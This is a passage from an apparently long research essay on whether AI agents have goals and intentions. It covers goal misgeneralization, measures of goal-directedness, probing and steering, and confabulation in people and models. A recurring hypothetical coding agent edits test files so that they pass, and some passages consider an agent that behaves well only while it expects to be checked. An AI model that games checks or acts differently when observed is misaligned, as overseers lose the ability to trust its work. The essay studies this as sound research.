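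The agent could also have learned to reach the end wall, which would have produced the same behavior, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

The system was trained with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic had learned something different from the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been during training. The actor ran past the place that the critic rated most highly, so it is hard to say which of the two represents the goal of the whole system.

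In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

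More varied training helps. The CoinRun agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which an agent trained only with the coin at the end kept learning, without rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved.

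These remedies work because someone noticed that the coin was always at the right-hand end. For a coding agent, repairing the program and making the tests pass go together in most training tasks, and there may be other coincidences that nobody has noticed.

Moving right might also not have been a goal at all, but a trained response in which seeing open ground made the policy likely to press the right-hand key. Langosco and colleagues addressed this doubt, though only in a small grid, with a method of Laurent Orseau's that compares how well a set of possible goals and a set of aimless policies predict a path. The method gave a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed to a policy that made its way to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. This distinguishes competent behaviour from breakdown, but a well-adapted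 trained response is also competent, so a high probability doesn't rule one out.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be at either end, and the mouse can tell which before it moves. The candidate goal is getting the cheese, with success worth +1 and failure −1. MEG measures how much better this goal predicts the mouse's moves than random guessing does.

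A mouse may want cheese and still blunder, so the goal has to yield predictions for mice of every level of competence. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids assuming anything further about the mouse. In a single decision, this gives an option *a* the probability

p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

where U is the expected value of an option and the sum covers all the options. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The score is then

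MEG = max over β of E[ln p(choice) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and E is the average over the choices the mouse really makes. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1. The score is ln 1 − ln(1/2), which is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it goes to the cheese nine times in ten, the best β is ln 3, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.9. The average of ln p is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, and adding 0.693 gives about 0.37. If the mouse chooses at random, using the goal to predict its choice is no better than guessing, and the score is 0.

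The definition has some sensible consequences. Doubling all the values doesn't change the score, and a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such consistent failure is no accident either.

They also tested MEG in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal next to a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When the goal covered two to four squares, the scores fell to between 17 and 21, because more policies would have reached it anyway. A search over many possible goals still produced scores above 30. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal than the one they had set predicted its behaviour better.

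A reflex can get the highest possible score. Suppose a puff of grit comes towards a man's eye half the time, and he blinks whenever it does and never otherwise. Let the candidate goal be that his eye is shut when grit comes and open at all other times. This goal perfectly predicts when he blinks, so he scores ln 2, the same as the mouse that never misses the cheese. But he doesn't blink for a reason, just as a patient doesn't kick for a reason when a doctor taps his knee.

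MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as evidence only, but more evidence of the same kind would not help here, because the man would go on blinking perfectly for years. Their measure covers only the circumstances in which someone observes the system. In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end always went together, so no one could tell from a score based on those levels which goal an agent had learned.

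The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If "produce exactly this output" counts as a possible goal, every system that always responds the same way to the same situation is maximally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there is little point in measuring how far a language model aims at its own text. A researcher has to choose some effect of the text instead, and if she chooses the wrong one, the score may be misleadingly low.

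### Whether the policy or its training adapts

Changing what blinking does could show whether the blinking man is acting on purpose or by reflex. Suppose a device blew grit into his eye only when he blinked. If he were blinking to protect his eyes, he would try to keep them open, while a reflex would carry on as before.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on this difference, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

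They too use a mouse, this time on ice. It slides in the direction it chose three times in four and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse's probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. These figures swap if an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten. They also swap if she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that learns of either change and starts heading left is an agent on this definition.

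Hershberger's chicks mostly failed a test of this kind, because they kept running toward a food bowl that moved away from them. The test also resembles devaluation, except that the experimenter changes what an action leads to, not how much the animal wants the outcome.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from this definition that a thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, whereas its designers would have built it differently had they known about the wiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly. Most trained policies would change only if developers retrained them in the altered environment, so the training process counts as an agent and the finished policy generally does not.

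An explanation of why a system behaves as it does can reasonably include its training. But an agent acts for a reason only if it takes some consideration to count in favour of the act, and a training process that adapts over a million games does not supply the resulting policy with such a consideration. In the thermostat's case, the designer had the reason.

A language-model agent can adapt even with a fixed network, because each new message becomes part of what it responds to. Suppose a user tells two coding agents that the grader will restore the original test files before running them, so editing them achieves nothing. One agent stops editing them at once. The other stops only after its developers retrain it on many tasks in which edits failed. The training process adapts in both cases, but only the first agent adapts itself, and only its behaviour suggests that it edited the files because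 of what editing would achieve.

MacDermott worked on the 2022 definition, but he and his colleagues later criticised the method that goes with it. The method uses a causal diagram that distinguishes ordinary events, such as the mouse's move, from the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. They point out that one can describe the same situation with or without separate mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. They also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that their own measure, unlike the 2022 definition, doesn't take into account what a system would do if circumstances changed.

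### Guaranteeing the outcome

An agent's action has many effects, and the agent does not intend all of them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for which ones it intends. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if, with that outcome guaranteed, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. For instance, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would gain nothing by watering them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

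Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had used the same kind of comparison in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) to define the intention to *influence* something. According to Ward and colleagues, they misidentified which particular outcome an agent intends, because they required it to be the best one possible. For a program that recommends videos and tries to maximise viewing time, the best outcome is a user who falls asleep with the app running. On the older definition, the program intends the user to watch only when she falls asleep, which it can't bring about, and not when it shows her something addictive. On the newer definition, it intends her to watch when it shows her something addictive, but not when she falls asleep.

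Suppose our coding agent gets 10 points for passing the tests, loses 2 points for editing them, and gets 0 for doing nothing. Editing the tests therefore scores 8. We can now guarantee one effect of the edit at a time and see how doing nothing would then score.

| What someone guarantees | Editing the tests | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| The tests pass | 8 | 10 |
| The log file gets longer | 8 | 0 |
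| The expected value in the test file changes | 8 | 10 |

If the tests are certain to pass, doing nothing scores 10, more than 8, so the agent intended them to pass. If only a longer log file is certain, doing nothing still scores 0, so the longer log was a side effect. The agent also intended the changed value in the test file, as a means, because the tests pass once the value has changed.

Guaranteeing both a pass and a longer log would also make doing nothing score 10. To exclude such side effects, Ward and colleagues count only the smallest sets of outcomes that are enough. This condition also handles people who act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 7, so giving scores 5. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would score only 4,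 but with two guaranteed it would score 8. Any two benefits are therefore enough, and since each belongs to such a pair, she intends all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because no smallest set includes it.

The user's new belief that the program works is another side effect of the agent's edit, even if the agent was certain that she would form it. This fits the case of the man at the pump, who knows that the water is poisoned but doesn't care, better than it fits the law. Ward and colleagues point out that they define only direct intent, while a broader legal notion also covers nearly certain side effects, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it.

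The definition has more difficulty with Davidson's question about Larry, who wants both a haircut and a soda but goes to Gus only for the haircut. Suppose the haircut is worth 10, the soda 3 and the trip -2, so going scores 11. If Larry were guaranteed the haircut anyway, staying home would score 10, which is less than going. If he were guaranteed the soda as well, staying home would score 13, which is more. The definition therefore implies that he intends to get the soda. We could exclude the soda from the calculation on the grounds that it didn't move him, but only if we already knew which desire did. The definition shows which effects an agent's values give it reason to cause, but doesn't establish that all of those values moved it to act.

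### Fixing outcomes for real systems

Nobody can look up what a trained network values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, under which a system intended an outcome if its policy changes when someone holds that outcome fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however someone alters its situation, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Without those assumptions, the behavioural version could attribute intentions to almost anything that responds to change.

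Ward and colleagues first apply their definition to CoinRun. When researchers put the coin in front of the ordinary agent, it still went to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. This second conclusion seems less secure, because putting a coin in an agent's way changes what it sees as well as what it is sure to get. A stricter test would give the agent the coin's reward at the start and check whether it still went for the coin, as a policy that merely responds to the sight of coins would.

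They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. Its advice changed once help was certain, which is evidence that it had intended him to get help. In another test, the researchers instructed the model to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned bananas, but kept hinting if he had mentioned apples.

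In one odd result, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the added sentence may have led the model to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

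Researchers could run the same test on a coding agent by telling it that the grader will record a pass whatever it does. If the agent then stops editing the test files, it was probably editing them in order to pass. The test would also need a control like the apple, such as a notice of the same length that guarantees only a longer log file. If both notices stop the edits, the agent may have stopped because it now suspects someone is watching.

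### Newer measures

Later measures differ in their assumptions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for use after an autonomous system has caused harm. They require a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. Engineers can build such a model for a car approaching a pedestrian, but it is hard to imagine one for everything a coding agent might do on a computer.

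In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a test that doesn't require such a model. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then average the five scores. An average of 3 puts a system on the second-highest of their five levels, where they recommend closer human supervision. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the proposal yet. The equal weights are questionable, because a system with no purpose could score 4 on everything else, average 3.2 and reach that level. They want to know how much oversight a system needs, and for this it may not matter if the system only behaves *as if* it had intentions.

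A common approach is to compare what a system does with the best way of reaching a given goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that this assumes the system can reach the goal. A coding agent that never gets the tests to pass may be trying hard but lack the skill, in which case its low score reflects its ability rather than its aim. Good behaviour can also mislead, because a system with a different goal may do what its developers want when that serves its own goal. One agent might leave the test files alone only while it expects someone to check them, while another has no inclination to edit them. On a task that someone does check, both would score the same.

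## Searching networks for plans and intentions, from 2022

If Davidson is right that the reason for an act is the one that helps to cause it, two agents with the same score on a task may still differ in what produces their behaviour. Researchers therefore look inside the network, either by reading information out of its activity (probing) or by changing the activity to see whether the behaviour changes too (steering).

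### Probing and steering

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a second, much smaller model that researchers train to predict something from these numbers alone. Suppose they want to know whether a network that plays a board game keeps track of a certain piece. They record activations from thousands of positions, label each recording with the square the piece was on, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe predicts the right square for the remaining recordings, the activations contain information about the piece's location.

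*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) traces much of this research to an experiment that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a language model on lists of moves in the game Othello without ever showing it a board. A probe could still recover the state of the board from the model's activations.

A successful probe can mislead in two ways. The probe itself may have computed the answer from clues in the activations, which is why researchers usually keep probes simple. Or the network may contain the information without using it. A perfect probe for desires would have found Larry's desire for a soda as he set off to the barber, although he went only because he wanted a haircut.

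Steering helps with the problem of unused information. If researchers push the activations towards "the piece is on the left" and the network starts to play as if the piece were there, that information can affect its moves. But making Larry thirsty enough would send him to Gus on a day when he didn't need a haircut, and this wouldn't show that thirst had sent him there last week. Removing a state that was already present is usually more informative, because it tests whether the behaviour depended on that state.

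### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is model-free, which means its developers did not give it a model of what its moves lead to. Networks of this design still play better when they have more time to compute, which suggests that they plan, although complicated rules of thumb might also produce this improvement.

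Bush and colleagues say that a network plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Nobody can know the right answer until the game is over, so a probe that gives it mid-game is predicting what the network will do.

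Each layer of the network has 32 activations for every square. A probe has one adjustable weight for each combination of an activation and a possible answer. With five possible answers, that makes 160 weights, too few for the probe to do much of the puzzle-solving itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Comparison probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the original probes were using results the network had already computed.

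Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network first formed a path along a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Several paths grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. During training, such plans appeared together with the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time. By altering the activations that encoded the paths, Bush and colleagues could steer the network into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

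This complicates the contrast between planning and stored values. "Model-free" describes how developers set up and trained this network, but the finished network predicts what its moves will do. It might still fail a devaluation test, because it could plan expertly how to reach the targets and yet be unable to give them up if solving the puzzle no longer brought any reward.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

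A language model produces text one fragment at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used rhymes to test whether a model nonetheless plans further ahead. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and extends it.

Lindsey's group gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its activations already represented "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model produced "green" even though it doesn't rhyme.

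These were a few examples from one model, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 openly available models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes and used 85 of these to calculate a steering vector, which is a list of numbers to add to the activations:

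steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

If one activation averages 0.2 at the end of lines that rhyme with "sing" and 0.8 at the end of lines that rhyme with "light", its entry in the vector is 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.9. The researchers added the vector at a single point, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and then let the model write normally.

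After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote, "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers steered it towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote, "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. Steering worked substantially less well in the models that were worst at rhyming.

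To check whether the vector did more than make certain sounds likelier at the end of a line, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word and had the model complete what was left. Even a reader who has never seen the first line might complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light". The model completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their own. So the vector also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. Similarly, when the researchers steered a model's answer to a question from "eye" towards "heart", it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. They found such an effect in all 23 models.

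In one model they also traced how the plan reaches the later words. After a line about a house of "reddish brick", this model was normally more likely to end the couplet with "every trick" than with "sun and rain", and steering reversed this. A score comparing the second ending with the first rose from −2.6 to 5.48. The researchers then turned steering off, but set two small components, which copy information from earlier in the text, to their activations from the steered run. The score rose to 4.61, which is 89% of the increase under full steering. Across four couplets, the two components accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect.

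### An agent with a mistaken map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies probing to an agent that acts over many steps. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls, and the model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in seven-by-seven grids and 79% in fifteen-by-fifteen grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

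When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key on it 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training data, since collecting keys is common in games. The detours alone don't show whether the agent was pursuing the key or merely reacting to the sight of it.

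The researchers also probed the activations just before the agent started reasoning about a move. A probe with an extra layer identified about 70% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe never reached 40%. The resulting map was blurred, with the agent and the goal spread over several neighbouring squares.

This map may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On eleven-by-eleven grids, 74% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was only 37%. Some of these matches will be due to chance, but in at least some cases the agent seems to have been heading for the goal while mistaken about where things were.

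Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once, so that it couldn't guess later moves from its own earlier predictions. From activations recorded before the agent reasoned, it got the first move right 40% of the time and the first four moves right 13% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% and 0.4%. After the agent had reasoned, the figures were 54% and 9%, which suggests that reasoning made the activations more informative about the next move and less informative about later ones. The activations therefore contain some information about a plan, though not much beyond the first few moves. The researchers did not test whether changing the map or the plan would change the agent's moves, so either might have no effect on them, like Larry's desire for a soda.

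### Williams's five marks of an intention

A state can represent an outcome and influence behaviour without being an intention. The philosopher Iwan Williams explains what more he would look for in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. He draws on Bratman for five typical marks of an intention:

- It has a directive function. The belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to fit the fridge, while the intention to put beer there is supposed to make the fridge fit it.
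- It can concern the distant future, as an intention to retire does.
- It can be abstract. Someone can intend to find a well-paid job without having any particular job in mind.
- It involves commitment. A woman may want to eat a cake and also want to lose weight, but once she intends to eat it, she has settled the matter and won't reopen it without a reason.
- It plays a role in planning. If she intends to go away next summer, she needs to buy tickets, and she can't also plan to spend those weeks at home.

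Williams compares these marks with the representation of "rabbit" and with the function vectors described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2024). When a model processes the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old", its activations contain a vector that makes it produce opposites. If researchers add this vector while the model processes the single word "common", the model outputs "rare".

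He finds the evidence mixed. The evidence for abstraction is fairly good, since the vector for opposites doesn't specify any particular word. Both kinds of state can also concern words some way ahead, though an intention to retire can concern events much further ahead. The evidence for planning is also fairly good, because the need for a rhyme activates a representation of "rabbit", which then shapes the words before it. Directive function is less certain. Both kinds of state cause outputs, but on some accounts a state has a function only if something selected it for that effect, and a model's initial training selects for *predicting* existing text.

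Williams thinks the states fall furthest short on commitment. "Rabbit" and "habit" are active at once, and both influence the line. The software then draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt might produce "rabbit" seven times in ten and another rhyme the rest of the time. Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and that there may be no simple answer to whether they are intentions.

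Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and that it often influences how they carry out Plan A. This is a good reply to the point that both words are active, but a weaker one to the point about chance. A cook who keeps pasta in the cupboard in case the fish is off has still decided on fish, and he won't serve pasta three nights in ten when the fish is fine.

### Whether internal evidence is too fragile

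Friedman and Duede object more generally that internal findings are too fragile to identify beliefs or intentions unless researchers also study behaviour in many settings. Suppose a lawyer treats her client as innocent throughout a trial. She may believe the client is innocent, or only accept it for the trial. To find out, we would watch what she says at home or when the stakes change. Researchers who use a probe to find "the client is innocent" marked as true in a network cannot tell from that alone whether the network believes it or only accepts it.

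A probe's results also depend on the concepts researchers bring to it. In the Othello research, classifying squares as black or white gave very different results from classifying them by whose turn it was. One probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true failed when researchers added "not" to the sentences. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, Friedman and Duede say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

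A result about function vectors supports their worry. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that vectors extracted for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. A researcher who knew only the vector from one format could easily miss the concept in the other. But the paper also reports other vectors that represent concepts more stably, so a search that covers several formats can do better.

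The stronger internal studies already rely on behaviour, which is the best answer to Friedman and Duede. Bush and colleagues labelled their data with what the network went on to do, and steering is itself an experiment on behaviour. Results from one setting are fragile, which is a reason to probe and steer in more settings. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, but deny that these are the largest part of the explanation.

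Behavioural evidence also has limits. Watching Larry in many settings would show what he tends to want, but might not show which desire he acted on when he went out on a particular day. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds that an agent with the wrong goal and an agent with a wrong map can behave very similarly. More tests might distinguish those two, but they would help less with an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

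### From steering an output to acting for an outcome

Suppose researchers find a state in the coding agent that represents the tests passing, and the agent stops editing test files when they suppress it. This would show that the representation was causing the edits. It wouldn't follow that the agent edited the files in order to make the tests pass, because the climber's thought of being rid of the weight also caused his hands to open, and he did not let go on purpose.

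The rhyme experiments make the crudest version of this worry unlikely, since nervousness would not produce words that lead up to "light". But a state might produce suitable steps in familiar circumstances and fail to adjust them when something gets in the way. Ward (2026), not the same Ward who defined intention in terms of guaranteeing outcomes, argues that directive representations help to explain how a system reaches an outcome under varying conditions. Researchers could test for this kind of adjustment by forcing an awkward word into the middle of a steered line and seeing whether the model changes the remaining words to reach its rhyme. For the coding agent, they could lock the test files and see whether the same state then leads it to repair the program.

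An agent that passed this test would be guiding its behaviour towards an outcome, but it might still see nothing good in that outcome. When Lindsey's group inserted "green", the model produced the word although it didn't fit the rhyme, much as Quinn's man turns on a radio without seeing any good in it. This doesn't show that the model had no reason for "rabbit", since a person who usually acts for reasons might also do something pointless if an urge were implanted in her brain. When nothing was inserted, the need for a rhyme seems to have led the model to "rabbit".

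To establish that the model wrote "rabbit" *because* it rhymed, researchers would need to show that the word loses its influence when the couplet no longer has to rhyme. Similarly, if the coding agent edits the tests in order to pass them, the state that represents passing should stop producing edits once the agent learns that passing no longer matters. This devaluation test would track the state inside the network as well as the behaviour.

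## Whether agents know their own reasons: people since 1977, language models since 2023

We usually learn why people do things by asking them. If a woman vacuuming at seven in the morning says that she will have no time later, we believe her unless we suspect that she is lying. Philosophers call the special standing we give her explanation first-person authority. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people deserve so much trust, and since 2023 researchers have found similar problems with the explanations that language models give. Asking a coding agent why it edited a test may therefore not reveal the reason.

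### Why we take people's word

Severin Schroeder, following Wittgenstein, argues in *Reasons and First-Person Authority* (2017) that a person's reason is what she could sincerely answer if someone asked, "Why are you doing that?" He rejects the idea that people know their reasons because they have a good view of their own minds. He compares reasons with pain. If I can sincerely say that something feels painful, then it does, and there is no further fact for me to get wrong. I can always be wrong about causes, however. A man who jumps at a flash of light seems to know at once what made him jump, but an electrode in his brain might have done it.

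Schroeder illustrates this with Fanny Robin, a character in a Thomas Hardy novel, who throws a snowball at a wall. An onlooker is puzzled until she throws another at an upstairs window and he realises that she wants to attract Sergeant Troy's attention. If she had instead said, "I want to hit that window", her words would have expressed the same want and belief as the second throw. So her ability to explain herself is no more surprising than her ability to throw again, and it doesn't require her to remember what went through her mind.

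An agent has less authority about her own reasons as time passes, since people forget what they wanted months ago. Suppose a man decides to buy a bicycle out of pity for a struggling shopkeeper, but by the time he pays, he is thinking only of the weekend rides he now looks forward to. According to Schroeder, the rides are his reason, and the pity is only part of the history of the purchase.

This answers Davidson's question about Larry, perhaps too quickly. On this view, Larry's reason for going to the barber is whichever one he would sincerely give. Schroeder considers a man who is jealous without realising it and tells someone off for rudeness far more angrily than the rudeness deserves. Schroeder says that the rudeness was his reason and that jealousy explains only the excess anger. But the self-deceived hospital donor is sincere too, and if he gives only when his neighbours are watching,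 it is hard to accept that kindness is his reason. Schroeder requires people's words to be reasonably consistent with the rest of their behaviour before we can attribute reasons to them at all. If that requirement excludes the donor's answer, sincerity isn't enough.

### Stockings and word pairs

The best-known evidence that people don't reliably know their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why they chose a pair, nobody mentioned its position, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

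In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising pairs meant to prompt a particular answer, such as the brand name Tide, doubled the frequency of that answer from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

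People also reported influences that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave students an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the extract more moving. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted much the same effect.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses much as an outsider would, by asking what could plausibly have caused them. On this view, people are right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Psychologists and philosophers now say that someone confabulates when she sincerely gives an explanation she has in effect made up.

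Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their results are also about groups. If memorising a word pair raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, then about half of those who say it would have said it anyway, and their explanation, "My mother uses Tide", may be true.

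### A reason and the cause of having it

Some philosophers deny that the stocking study is about people's reasons. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, distinguishes the consideration on which someone acts from whatever leads her to see things that way. The shopper's reason is that this pair seems to have a finer knit, and its position may have made it seem so. BSE can be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying, and the position of the stockings may likewise be the reason for the shopper's choice without being *her* reason. Schroeder agrees, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

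The distinction also matters in hiring. In an example from Sandis, Frank gives a job to Arno instead of Maureen because he thinks Arno types faster. In fact Maureen types just as fast, and Frank believes otherwise because of an unconscious bias against women. He is right about which consideration he acted on but wrong about why he believed it. If we said that Maureen's sex was his reason, we would be accusing him of a different offence.

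This reply works only if the shopper thought the knit was finer *before* she chose. She may instead have picked a pair for no reason and noticed its fine knit only when asked to explain her choice. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* takes this view because the stockings were identical and so gave people no reason to prefer one pair. But identical pairs can look different, so she could still have chosen one because its knit looked finer. Nisbett and Wilson recorded only what people chose and what they said afterwards, which doesn't show whether the shopper reported, in Wittgenstein's terms, the way she went or only a way she could have gone.

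### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of each person's fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen. People noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who said later that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%.

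Most people then explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had really chosen; one said "she smiled" about a woman who looked solemn. On average, these explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those people gave for their real choices. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call this effect choice blindness and present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

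So a fluent and confident explanation is weak evidence that the person acted for the reason she gives. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which the explanations of real choices were false too, but that doesn't follow. Sandis points out that nobody had a reason for choosing the wrong photograph, because nobody chose it. Someone who invents a reason in that situation is not mistaken about a reason she had.

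People may also notice more than they admit. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment on a computer with colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. The 41 participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not pointed out. Ten people had pointed out none, and nine of them said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

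With black-and-white faces, which are closer to those in the original experiment, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Their pupils still widened more at a swapped face than at one they had chosen, even when they never reported the swap. A wider pupil shows that something in the person reacted to the swap, but not that she knew about it.

Other experiments also suggest that people keep some information about their original choice. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered 88 participants' ratings of faces by three points out of ten. The participants missed about 41% of the changes, but when asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in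 political decisions*, altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina and found that people were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change.

### Doing better than an observer

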